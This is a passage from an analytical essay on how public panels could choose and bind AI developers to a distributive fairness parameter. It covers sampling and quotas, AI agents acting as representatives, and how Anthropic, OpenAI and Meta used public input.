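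The worst-off should not necessarily have more votes, since well-served members may be generous and badly served ones may not want a high ε. Giving the worst-off extra votes because they deserve priority would also assume part of what the panel is meant to decide. Organizers could instead give them extra seats without extra voting power. With 12 badly served people on a panel of 40, organizers could count each of their votes as a sixth of a vote and each other vote as about 1.36, which restores the 5% and 95% shares. The badly served members would then have a real presence in the discussion without their numbers deciding the result. Organizers could also publish the two groups' answers separately.

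### The developers' samples

None of the AI developers appears to have selected participants by how well AI served them. They mostly tried to resemble a population.

| Exercise | Where participants lived | Size | Recruitment | Matching or quotas | Main exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | United States | 1,002 | Survey company | Age, gender, income, geography | People unfamiliar with generative AI |
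| Meta, 2023 | Brazil, Germany, Spain, United States | 1,545 | Opt-in online panels | Weighted by age, gender and education, plus race in the US | People who had no interest in deliberating |
| Meta, 2024 | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey | 887 | Polling firms | Representative by gender | People who spoke none of four languages |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 19 countries, about a third in the US | About 1,000 | Unspecified | A spread of ages, genders, races, education and AI use | People who could not read English |
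| Industry-wide forum, 2025 | India, United States | 503 | Polling firms | Described as nationally representative | None announced |
| Meta (wearables), 2025 | India, United States | 550 | Polling firms | Described as representative | In the US, people who spoke no English |
| Google DeepMind, 2026 | United States | 746 | Online research platform | Age, gender, race or ethnicity, political affiliation | People who failed an attention check |

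Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project recruited participants through PureSpectrum. *Collective Constitutional AI* explains that they could not match the sample by race because they relied on PureSpectrum's demographic categories. They also screened out people who had neither read news about generative AI nor discussed it with family and friends, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. *Collective Constitutional AI* assumes that the filter did not bias the sample much, citing a survey in which 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. But the other 42% had not, so the filter could have removed a large part of the public. A citizens' assembly teaches its members about the subject instead, which takes longer but keeps people unfamiliar with it on the panel.

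OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a more international sample, including people in Mexico, South Africa, Chile, India, Kenya and Japan. Participants could explain their rankings in their own language but had to read the chatbot's answers in English. This requirement probably excluded many of the people whom chatbots serve worst, since models tend to do less well in languages with little training text. OpenAI acknowledges that its criteria introduced selection bias and that the sample was small relative to the world's population. A third of participants were in the United States, and the other 18 countries averaged about 37 each. An earlier assembly run with OpenAI had 1,000 participants, all American, according to a transcript from PDIS, a Taiwanese government office for digital innovation.

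Meta's 2023 forum has the most detailed recruitment figures. The polling firm YouGov interviewed members of its online panels in four countries that Meta had chosen and asked whether they would like to take part. Chang and colleagues report how many people remained at each stage.

| Stage | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interviewed | 4,003 | 4,272 | 3,987 | 4,082 | 16,344 |
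| Expressed interest | 1,533 | 1,296 | 1,290 | 1,357 | 5,476 |
| Invited to the forum | 1,061 | 1,005 | 940 | 968 | 3,974 |
| Took part | 336 | 402 | 414 | 393 | 1,545 |
| Turnout among those invited | 31.7% | 40.0% | 44.0% | 40.6% | 38.9% |

Two-thirds of the people interviewed had no interest in deliberating, and fewer than one in ten took part. The control group of 1,108 came only from people who had expressed interest. Before the deliberation, its members mostly held views similar to the participants', although in Germany the two groups differed significantly on 13 of 36 proposals. The comparison helps isolate the effect of deliberation, but it can't show whether people willing to deliberate resemble those who are not.

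Chang and colleagues think the results generalize to each country's population because YouGov weighted them. Weighting makes answers from underrepresented groups count more. In Brazil, 26 of the 336 participants (7.7%) had no more than a primary education. Their share is 21.7% in a later table, apparently after weighting, so each of their answers counted nearly three times as much as it would have without weighting.

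That corrects the average but doesn't change who took part in each discussion. If the Brazilian groups had about ten people each, there were around 34 groups, and at least eight of them had no one with only a primary education. In Spain, only four participants had so little schooling. Chang and colleagues report that support for predictable chatbot answers was 30 to 40 percentage points lower in this group than among other Spaniards, but four people are far too few to establish such a gap.

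The weights also did not adjust for experience with AI. About 60% of the American participants had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot, and support for letting people use chatbots however they liked was 20 to 30 points higher among users than non-users. If only 30% of the American public had used one, the forum's results would have overstated public support by roughly 6 to 9 points, unless the demographic weights corrected for some of the difference.

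Meta held its 2024 forum in five countries partly to extend public input "beyond the Global North", as Stanford's announcement put it. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* describes the sample as representative by gender and varied in age, education and urban or rural residence. Large majorities of participants had already used AI. They deliberated in English, Hindi, Turkish or Arabic, so Nigerians who spoke only Hausa, for example, could not join. A control group of 1,033 people completed the questionnaires without deliberating.

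Serban's *Deliberating AI in India* gives figures for what appears to be the Indian part of this forum. Of 1,068 people in the first survey, 570 entered the participant and control groups, and fewer than half of those (271) completed the final survey. Meta says it helps participants with technology, internet access and childcare where necessary, which should make it easier for poorer people to attend.

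The industry-wide forum of November 2025 brought in other companies, including Microsoft and PayPal. The organizers say in the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* that academics and non-profits checked the briefing materials for balance. Such checks guard against biased information but do not make up for missing participants.

The forum on AI wearables that month had 319 American participants (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026). They closely resembled the control group in age, gender, education and place of residence, and 24% lived in rural areas. Only 4.3%, or about 14 people, had not finished high school. After deliberating, those without a high-school diploma rated the idea of letting companies decide how people use AI glasses at work or school 1.65 out of 10 on average. High-school graduates without further education rated it 5.31, but comparisons between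 pairs of education groups were not statistically significant. The least educated Americans may well disagree strongly with everyone else on this, but a sample of about 14 is too small to tell.

### Lotteries, quotas and drop-outs

Organizers of a citizens' assembly usually send invitations to thousands of randomly chosen people and draw the members from those who accept. Volunteers tend to be better educated than people who decline, according to Harvard SEAS's *Can AI make democracy fairer?*, so choosing among them at random would carry that imbalance into the panel. Organizers therefore set quotas, such as between 19 and 21 women on a panel of 40.

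Quotas make volunteers' chances of selection unequal. Suppose 80 graduates and 20 non-graduates volunteer for a panel of 20, in a country where 40% of adults are graduates. A representative panel needs 8 graduates and 12 non-graduates, so each graduate has a 10% chance of a place and each non-graduate a 60% chance. With quotas for age, gender, region and education at once, a volunteer with an unusual combination of characteristics may be hard to fit into any panel.

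Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies*, found that a widely used selection method gave some volunteers almost no chance of being chosen. For one real panel of 110, drawn from 1,727 volunteers, the average chance was 6.4%, but the method gave at least one person a chance of no more than 0.03%. Their algorithm, LEXIMIN, gave every volunteer a chance of at least 2.6% while meeting the same quotas.

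LEXIMIN computes a lottery over complete panels that meet the quotas. It makes the lowest individual chance of serving as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on, before drawing one panel at random. This applies maximin to the chance of serving. Flanigan and colleagues show that the same approach works with other measures of fairness, including the geometric mean (ε = 1) and the Atkinson indices, which have their own inequality-aversion parameter. At ε = 0 every lottery scores the same, because the volunteers' chances always add up to the number of seats. An organizer who draws a panel to choose ε has therefore already used some value of ε, or let the software set it.

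Selecting fairly among volunteers still leaves out people who declined an invitation or never received one. A quota for non-graduates is likewise filled by those who wanted to attend, and they may be more confident or more interested in politics than other non-graduates. An organizer could add quotas based on how well an AI system serves people, but a developer would first have to measure who is badly served and how many of them there are.

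A carefully balanced panel can become unbalanced if members drop out before it meets. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) examined drop-outs from 25 assemblies in the United States and Canada. Drop-out rates were higher among the young, among Indigenous people and other racial minorities, and among those with insecure housing or the least schooling. Likely causes include illness, work, transport and childcare problems, which are harder to overcome with little money.

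Differences in dropout rates could undo an effort to include the worst-off. If a panel of 50 had 10 badly served members, and 30% of them dropped out compared with 10% of the others, 7 badly served members and 36 others would remain. The badly served share would fall from 20% to about 16%.

Organizers often choose alternates in advance, because they cannot recruit new members on the first morning. Some select a duplicate panel, while others invite extra people from groups in which they expect drop-outs. Assos and colleagues instead use data from past assemblies to estimate each member's chance of dropping out, then choose the alternates most likely to restore the quotas. In simulations where the estimates were correct, a set of alternates half the size of the panel did as well as replacements chosen from all the remaining volunteers after members dropped out.

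The method did less well on actual drop-outs from three American assemblies. In two of them, a version that assumed everyone was equally likely to drop out chose better alternates, which suggests that the drop-out estimates for those assemblies were poor. Better records would help, but paying members and arranging childcare might help more, since an alternate with the same age and education may still lack the experience of the person who could not come.

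### Members of a 5% minority

The size of a panel limits what it can find out about a small group. If 5% of a population belongs to a minority and organizers sample at random, they can expect about five members of that minority on a panel of 100.

| Panel size | Expected minority members | Usual range (about 95% of draws) | Margin of error for the minority's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.5 | 0 to 5 | Too few to estimate |
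| 500 | 25 | 16 to 35 | About 20 points |
| 1,000 | 50 | 37 to 64 | About 14 points |

A random panel of 50 has a 7.7% chance (0.95⁵⁰) of including no one from a minority that makes up 5% of the population. A quota can guarantee two or three members. A sample of 1,000 would include about 50, and if half of them favored policy C, the share among the whole minority could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 64%. Anthropic's 2025 survey of nearly 52,000 Americans would have included about 2,600 members of such a minority, enough for a precise estimate, but its respondents did not deliberate.

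People with overlapping disadvantages are even harder to represent. If 5% of people have a particular disability, 5% speak a minority language and the two are unrelated, only 0.25% belong to both groups. A panel of 1,000 would include two or three of them, even though they might be the people an AI assistant serves worst.

Larger panels also do little for the discussion, because members talk in small groups. If organizers assign people to groups of ten at random, about 60% of the groups have no minority members, whether the panel has 500 members or 5,000. A minority member is the only one in their group about 63% of the time. Organizers can put several minority members together so that none has to speak for the minority alone, but then fewer groups hear from any of them.

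*Federated Assemblies* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2024) proposes linking separate assemblies to address some of their limits. An ethnic group, for instance, could hold its own assembly, and a joint assembly would draw its members from that one and others. The group could then work out what it wanted before meeting everyone else. But the proposal gives each assembly seats in proportion to the number of people it represents, so a 5% minority would still have about 5% of the seats in the joint assembly.

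A panel's makeup depends on which population organizers sample. People whom an assistant serves badly may be a small minority in the United States but a much larger share of the world's population. A national panel could therefore represent its country well and still exclude most of the people with the strongest claim to priority.

### AI agents as representatives

Software could let more people take part than any panel can seat. Google DeepMind researchers have tested AI agents that interview a person and then argue for that person's views in discussion with other agents. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, began with simulated people and asked the agents to agree on written policies. All 1,000 discussions ended at the earliest possible point because the agents already agreed. The researchers then asked the agents to divide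 a fixed budget among four priorities instead, so that more money for one meant less for another. On privacy, the priorities included limits on government surveillance and people's ownership of their data.

In the main experiment, 746 Americans from the research platform Prolific each tried three ways of setting a budget, in random order. In the first, direct discussion, the participant debated with four AI agents that played other people. In the second, an agent interviewed the participant and then debated in their place. In the third, a single AI model interviewed the participant and wrote the budget from that interview and four simulated ones, without a debate.

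Participants rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 for direct discussion, 6.9 for an agent and 6.1 for the single AI. Anthis and colleagues report that agents closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68% comes from one questionnaire, and the effect sizes for their other two satisfaction measures imply about 58% and 40%. Perceived fairness did not differ significantly between agents and direct discussion.

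Even the participants who took part directly in this experiment talked only to machines. When the researchers asked participants to compare an agent with a discussion among people, which they had not experienced, opinion split evenly. Participants changed their own budgets by an average of 13.9 percentage points when an agent spoke for them, slightly less than the 15.4 points in direct discussion. People who send an agent to a debate lose some of the opportunity to reconsider their views, and that opportunity is a large part of the case for deliberation.

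An agent's instructions changed its influence, which is the more serious problem for representing the worst-off. In 5,947 discussions among agents representing simulated people, the final budget came closer to a person's wishes if that person told the agent to write longer messages, cooperate less or state preferences in numbers. Exaggerating the numbers worked less well than stating them plainly. Agents also had more influence if they spoke later or ran on Claude Opus 5 rather than one of four other models. In the human experiment, 80% of participants were moderately or extremely worried that people could manipulate such a system.

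In a debate about ε, confident writers who knew these techniques could shift the result toward their own preferences, and people with little experience of AI would probably have less influence. Organizers could give everyone the same model and word limit and vary the speaking order. Anthis and colleagues suggest a fixed number of turns per agent but have not tested it. None of these rules would help someone whose agent misunderstood them during the interview. An agent will probably represent a person badly if its model handles that person's language or disability badly.

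## What developers did with the results

Developers treated the public's answers as advice. Anthropic added one principle from its 2023 exercise to the rules for Claude. OpenAI clarified parts of its Model Spec but kept limits that many of its participants wanted to loosen. None of these exercises appears to have obliged a company to do anything. A panel whose choice of ε was also only advisory could represent the public well, deliberate carefully and still have no effect on who benefits from a system.

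### From advice to a binding decision

In 1969 Sherry Arnstein ranked forms of citizen participation on a ladder by how much power they give citizens. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the ladder's three main parts. At the bottom, officials stage participation to legitimize a decision they have already made. In the middle, which Arnstein called tokenism, they inform or consult citizens but can ignore them. At the top, citizens are partners, hold delegated authority or have full control. Beltoft and colleagues do not consider consultation illegitimate in itself, but they ask organizers to state which kind of participation they are offering, because confusing advice with authority hides who has power over the result.

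*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) offers a finer scale called the Democracy Levels. It draws on the levels of automation for self-driving cars, in which responsibility passes in stages from the driver to the machine. In the Democracy Levels, authority passes from a company or government to a democratic process. The table applies the six levels to a choice of ε.

| Level | Who decides on ε |
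|---|---|
| L0, unilateral | The developer sets ε itself. |
| L1, informing | A panel recommends a range, and the developer does what it likes with the advice. |
| L2, specifying | The developer must use the panel's range unless it amends or vetoes it by a process or criteria fixed beforehand. |
| L3, binding | The developer must use the panel's range unless a process set up beforehand finds it infeasible. |
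| L4, initiation | A condition agreed in advance, such as the release of a new model, automatically starts another binding panel. |
| L5, metagovernance | Democratic bodies also decide when panels meet and how they work. |

A company can be at different levels for different decisions. Meta's Oversight Board reviews the company's decisions about what people may post. Ovadya and colleagues put its rulings on individual posts at L4, because they regularly bind Meta, but its advice on general policy at L1. A developer could similarly divide authority over ε by letting a panel overrule it on individual complaints of unfair treatment while keeping control of the general exchange rate between users.

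Ovadya and colleagues, two of whom worked at Meta, rate the company's forums L1 and describe Anthropic's 2023 exercise as arguably a move from L0 to L1. The other ratings below are based on their definitions, but cover exercises they did not rate.

| Exercise | What happened to the results | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Anthropic trained a research model on the public's principles and later added one to Claude's constitution | L0 to L1 |
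| OpenAI grants, 2023 | The teams mainly produced procedures, so there was little for OpenAI to adopt | None |
| Meta, 2023 and 2024 | The forums informed policies and product decisions | L1 |
| OpenAI pilot studies, early 2025 | Early findings led to some changes in the Model Spec | L1 |
| OpenAI collective alignment, 2025 | OpenAI adopted some proposals, deferred others and set others aside | L1 |
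| Industry-wide forum, 2025 | Participants gave individual opinions, without a collective decision | L1 at most |
| Anthropic survey, 2025 | Respondents described hopes and fears, without proposing rules | L1 at most |

On Arnstein's ladder, the exercises at L1 all belong in the middle, since the company asked and then decided.

Anthropic could have reached L2 in 2023 by setting rules in advance for merging, rewording, and accepting or rejecting the public's statements. It could have reached L3 by committing to adopt the result. Neither step would have required a different question or a larger sample.

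But a higher level is not always better. Ovadya and colleagues warn that a binding commitment could force the developer to carry out a poor decision if participants are poorly informed or unrepresentative. Anthropic's participants voted without discussion or examples, so even a strong supporter of public control might have hesitated to make all 75 principles binding.

### One principle in Claude's constitution

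Anthropic used the public's list to train the research model, but took only one principle from it for the models it released. It confirmed the addition in *The Claude 3 Model Family*, which accompanied a release in March 2024. Under this principle, Claude should be understanding of people with disabilities and accessible to them. Most of the other principles in Claude's constitution had not changed from the May 2023 version.

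Anthropic also reported that the new principle had reduced the model's reliance on stereotypes, which fits the research model's results. The principle was easy to adopt because it had public support and a measured benefit, and nobody had to give anything up for it. Its adoption is therefore weak evidence of what Anthropic would do with a recommendation that made Claude worse for most of its paying users.

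In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of separate principles with a long document that explains its reasoning. According to *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic sought feedback from external experts and earlier Claude models. For future versions it expects to consult experts in law, philosophy, theology, psychology and other fields, and it hopes an outside community will form to critique such documents. The announcement mentions no vote, survey or panel of the public. Anthropic had surveyed almost 52,000 Americans weeks earlier, but it does not link that survey to the new text.

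Anthropic's constitution for Claude has two lead authors, Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith, and the company lists several Claude models among the other contributors. Anthropic calls the document the final authority on its vision for Claude and expects to change it in important ways. Carlsmith, speaking for himself, has suggested that such texts may one day be subject to official democratic processes as well as informal public scrutiny.

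The new format makes it hard to trace what became of the disability principle. The constitution includes the protection of vulnerable groups among the many values Claude should weigh, so much of the idea may survive. But Claude's trainers could follow a separate instruction about disability more directly than one value on a long list. A panel's range for ε could disappear in the same way if a developer rewrote the surrounding document, without anyone at the company deciding to reject it.

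### Changes to OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI has drawn on public input for its rules more regularly. In February 2025, *Sharing the latest Model Spec* described pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behavior and proposed rules. Early findings led to some changes, although OpenAI acknowledged that the studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives. The collective alignment study followed in August.

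Participants in the August study ranked chatbot answers instead of commenting on the rules, so OpenAI had to turn their rankings into proposed rule changes. It tried two methods. In the automated one, a reasoning model examined where participants disagreed with the Model Spec Ranker, suggested new wording, and tested whether the wording brought the ranker closer to the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model then checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, such as participants' concern about indirect signs of suicidal intent. However, a researcher cannot read the responses of a much larger group.

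OpenAI's staff then weighed the proposals against safety policy, product changes already under way and practical constraints. OpenAI acknowledges that it did not check the final proposals with participants, so its interpretation may differ from what they meant. This omission would matter more for a panel on ε, because its members would never have approved the value that specialists inferred from their answers.

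One adopted change concerned political persuasion. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary by a company that sells AI services, gives the old and new wording. The old text permitted general persuasive political content unless it exploited the characteristics of a person or group for manipulation. The new text permits political content for "an unspecified or broad audience" on the same condition, and adds that this applies to any topic, politician or party. The October 27 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) contains the new wording, so the public's views reached the published rules within two months.

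OwnYourAI also lists two proposals that OpenAI did not adopt. Many participants wanted political content tailored to particular people, which OpenAI rejected because of the risk of targeting individuals at scale. A large share supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI agreed with the aim but postponed it, pending more research and safeguards. The October Model Spec still prohibits both, except for erotica in scientific, artistic and similar contexts.

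The adopted change clarified something the Model Spec already permitted, while allowing tailored persuasion would have required OpenAI to reverse a prohibition. This fits the company's warning that it is less likely to adopt a public proposal the higher the affected rule ranks in its hierarchy. The highest rules, which OpenAI calls root-level, apply regardless of what anyone writes in a conversation. The lowest are guidelines that a user can override implicitly, as when a request for a realistic pirate overrides the guideline against swearing. The ban on targeted political manipulation is at the root level, and the ban on erotica is one level below it.

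A rule about ε would probably also have to be near the top. Suppose an assistant books clinic appointments for many patients and should give some priority to those who have waited longest. If patients could override that rule, each would have a reason to tell the assistant to put them first, so the rule would protect the worst-off only if users could not change it. OpenAI considers public proposals about rules that users cannot change the hardest to adopt.

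If ε instead determines how a developer divides its training effort, it is not an instruction to the model. OpenAI tries to keep training recipes out of the Model Spec because they can change while the intended behavior stays the same. But the document also includes promises about the company's own conduct, such as optimizing answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue. OpenAI could publish a range for ε alongside these promises.

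In March 2026 OpenAI reported that many changes since the first version had come from public feedback. It collects this feedback through forms, published critiques and efforts to gather democratic input, but the public has no vote on the text. Anyone who works at OpenAI can propose a change, and a broad group of staff from different departments approves the final version.

### Meta's forums and Facebook's votes

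Ovadya and colleagues rate Meta's forums L1 because they only inform the company's decisions. The rating does not measure how much influence the forums had. A forum that led to ten product changes and one that led to none would both be rated L1, since Meta had the final say.

To show that its forums had influence, Meta would have to publish what it did about each proposal and which decisions it would otherwise have made differently. In 2023, for example, participants supported letting chatbots use past conversations if users knew about it and could delete their history. A delete button would fit that result, but Meta might have added one anyway because of privacy law or competition. Each company in the industry-wide forum would need to give its own account because it controls its own products.

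Meta also tried binding votes when it was still called Facebook. From 2009, its terms promised a vote on a proposed policy change if more than 7,000 users commented on it. The result would bind Facebook if more than 30% of active users took part. As written, the rules came close to L4 because users' comments could start a binding vote, but Facebook had set a turnout requirement that was almost impossible to meet.

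Facebook held its last user vote in December 2012. About 669,000 people voted, and 88% of them opposed the proposed changes. The result would have been binding only if roughly 300 million of Facebook's approximately one billion users had voted. Facebook adopted the changes, including one that ended user votes.

Facebook had a reasonable argument for a threshold, because fewer than one in a thousand users had voted and those who did were probably unusually concerned about the changes. A panel drawn by lottery largely avoids this problem, since it can represent people who would never have voted. But a developer could still set another condition that a panel would almost never meet. If it promised to adopt a range for ε only when 90% of members endorsed it, a panel as divided as the American health survey respondents would leave the developer's policy in place.

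### The dispute over legitimacy

Companies may gain legitimacy by consulting the public without giving up any power. *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024) examines projects commissioned by Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, describes the purpose, remit and outcome of each, and relates them to the broader aspirations of deliberative democracy. The remit is particularly important for distributive principles. If the company chooses when to consult people and what to ask, it can run an excellent forum on how chatty an assistant should be and never ask who should benefit from the assistant.

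Beltoft and colleagues warn of "participation washing", in which the people with authority invite contributions and then ignore them. They propose that any participant be able to suggest a rule or challenge an existing one, and that citizens sit with developers on the committee that decides. But they admit that the problem is hard to prevent by design and that they can only urge developers to take contributions seriously.

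*Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, criticizes Claude's constitution for making Anthropic the decision-maker. It also argues that such a thorough document appears to settle questions the public should still be debating. The second objection is less convincing when applied to distribution, because the constitution gives no weights for trading one person's benefit against another's, which leaves the choice to Anthropic's staff and to Claude. A published value of ε would look more final, but it would give opponents something definite to oppose.

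OpenAI's decision on political persuasion shows why a developer might keep the final say. Participants judged single conversations, in which a tailored argument might well help the person who asked for it. The October Model Spec describes a 41-year-old father who asks the model to change his mind about a candidate. OpenAI wants the model to give him relevant information and general arguments but no tailored persuasion. Otherwise, anyone could get manipulative material by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate. People who rank one conversation at a time are unlikely to notice that risk.

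OpenAI also considered whether a model could reliably infer a user's intent and whether a proposal was practical. Similarly, Ovadya and colleagues accept that a developer need not carry out even a binding decision if it proves technically or legally infeasible.

These reasons apply unevenly to ε. Choosing policy C (35 and 35) over policy B (60 and 30) makes a chatbot worse for one group and better for another, but it does not normally create a new danger for anyone else. The law could matter if a developer gave extra weight to groups defined by race or sex, which some countries might treat as discrimination. Feasibility is a real concern because training may not produce the distribution the panel chose.

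Whether cost should count as infeasibility is a harder question. Badly served users may bring in little revenue, so a company could call almost any demanding value of ε impractical. For its commitment to mean something, a developer would have to state beforehand how large a cost would justify departing from it.

A simulation by Beltoft and colleagues might seem to favor leaving developers in charge. In the simulation, 1,000 citizens proposed rules to a committee of 50, and some tried to insert harmful rules or overwhelm the committee with false claims of disagreement. When at least three-quarters of the citizens acted in bad faith, a committee with 25% developer seats typically ended up with only harmful rules, while one with 75% developer seats typically accepted none.

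This result depends mostly on the assumption that developers never act in bad faith. Even if every citizen on a committee with 75% developer seats is malicious, a harmful rule would get only about 17 or 18 of 50 votes on average, and it needs 25. The simulation also classifies every rule as harmful or harmless. A developer choosing ε has a financial interest in the answer, and honest committee members could disagree indefinitely because there is no agreed correct value.

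### What a binding choice of ε would require

A panel's choice can bind a developer only if outsiders can tell whether the developer has followed it. The developer would therefore have to publish a value or range for ε and the policy it selects. A promise to give "priority to the worse-off" would be too vague, because policies A, B and C all fit it. The developer would also have to keep to one benefit scale with a fixed zero point, such as the number of requests out of 100 that an assistant handles well.

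The developer must also fix the groups it will report on before training, because a company that could redraw them afterward could conceal the users it had failed. Suppose half of the second group receives 50 under policy B and the other half receives 10. The group still averages 30, so a report on two groups would show no problem. Reporting the halves separately lowers the score at ε = 1 from 42.4 to about 36.6.

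The next step is to test the trained system. Suppose the panel chose a range of 0.5 to 3 for ε, which selects B (60 and 30), and the developer promised at least 95% of B's score at every ε in that range, but the finished system gives the groups 62 and 27.

| ε | Score of policy B | Score of the finished system | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 43.7 | 42.7 | 98% |
| 1 | 42.4 | 40.9 | 96% |
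| 3 | 37.9 | 35.0 | 92% |

The system fails at ε = 3, although the total benefit has fallen by only one point, from 90 to 89. A developer that tested only the average would have missed the failure. Detecting it also requires a large sample. With 1,000 sampled requests from the second group, the margin of error is about three points, as large as the shortfall. With 10,000 requests, it is about one point.

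Developers with written rules still need such a test, because their models do not always follow those rules. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models from six developers against the developers' own published guidelines. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84%. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 79% and scored lower on avoiding political manipulation. Those models are now old, and OpenAI reports broad improvement since. In March 2026 it published a set of test scenarios that covers as much of the Model Spec as possible.

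Those scenarios test how a model responds to particular requests, whereas ε concerns how benefits are spread across everyone who uses the system. Outside evaluators could write their own scenarios for the Model Spec, but to check ε they would need data about real users that only the developer holds. A binding commitment would have to include access to that data.

If the developer departs from the panel's range, it should publish its reasons, the evidence for them and the name of whoever approved the decision. OpenAI sorted proposals into adopted, deferred and set aside, which is a useful start. For ε, each deferred item would also need a deadline, because a developer could otherwise defer an expensive recommendation forever. At L2 the developer could approve a departure under criteria it had published before the panel met. At L3 it could depart only if the range proved infeasible under a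 procedure agreed beforehand, and an outside body would be a more credible judge of that than the company.

Ovadya and colleagues distinguish a company's willingness to commit from its legal and technical ability to bind itself. Carlsmith describes one technical attempt, in which Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, abuse the power that AI gives them. This may restrain the use of an existing model, but the company can train another. A contract with an outside organization, or a condition attached to public funding, would be harder for a developer to undo. An assembly independent of the companies, like the one Landemore and Tang propose for the pace of AI development, could enforce a commitment even more credibly if it had legal powers.

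A binding choice also needs an end date. Ovadya and colleagues suggest that a decision could bind for two years or until a model passes a particular benchmark. For ε, a better trigger might be a change in the available policies. If a new training method could give the groups 70 and 34, the developer could adopt it without asking the panel, because both groups would do better than under B.

A new policy giving 85 and 24 would score higher than B at ε = 1 (45.2 against 42.4) but lower at ε = 3 (32.7 against 37.9), so a range of 0.5 to 3 would no longer select a single policy. The panel would have to narrow its range or choose between the two policies directly. A promise to reconvene a binding panel whenever this happened would be an L4 commitment. Training methods improve quickly, so the developer might have to reconvene the panel often.

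### Recording dissent and revising the choice

When a panel adopts one range, some members will usually be unhappy with it, and their reasons may be useful at the next review. Beltoft and colleagues propose a "living" constitution that records such disagreement. Their proposal is for national AI models with a public mandate, using Denmark as the example, but a company could use the same method.

Panels would label each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined. A provision is settled when members agree on it without serious objection. A contested provision has a main version and one or more minority versions, with a note of who supported each and why. An underdetermined provision deliberately leaves a matter open. A panel on ε could use that label if, for example, countries' laws differed on which groups a developer may favor.

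Suppose 60% of a panel wants a range that selects policy B, while 40% wants a higher range that selects C. The document would include both ranges, and the minority version would have the same standing as the main one. Beltoft and colleagues want the same body to write both versions, since someone else might express the minority's case badly. At each scheduled review, the panel could drop the minority version, keep it or make it the main one.

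To count as contested, a disagreement must survive informed discussion, concern values rather than facts, and belong to a constituency rather than scattered individuals. The last requirement fits ε poorly. Badly served users might support C as a group, and the document would then record their view. But people also disagree about distribution for reasons that have little to do with their social position. In Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiments, students' backgrounds did not predict which principle they chose. A 40% minority spread evenly across society would not qualify, though a constituency of the same size could. An organizer adapting the proposal for ε should probably drop that requirement.

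A developer with two recorded ranges still has to decide how to use them. Beltoft and colleagues suggest that a model could present several reasonable positions, use the main version by default while allowing minority versions in suitable settings, or refer the matter to a person. Presenting several positions does not help a company divide a training budget, because it has to choose one division. But the company could use the majority's range for its general assistant and the minority's for a version that a public agency offers to people in need.

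The record would also help outsiders judge the process over time, because without it nobody could see whether badly served users lost at every review. If they did, critics could investigate whether the organizers had stacked the panel or withheld information. Repeated losses would not prove that they had, since most people might disagree with those users after hearing their case.

Frequent revision can create a backlog. Even when nobody in the simulation acted in bad faith, the committee finished with an average of 465 items waiting, because it could handle only 20 in each round. Only 77% of the harmless proposals had made it into the document. A panel that reviewed only ε, the benefit scale and the developer's reasons for any departure would have much less to get through.
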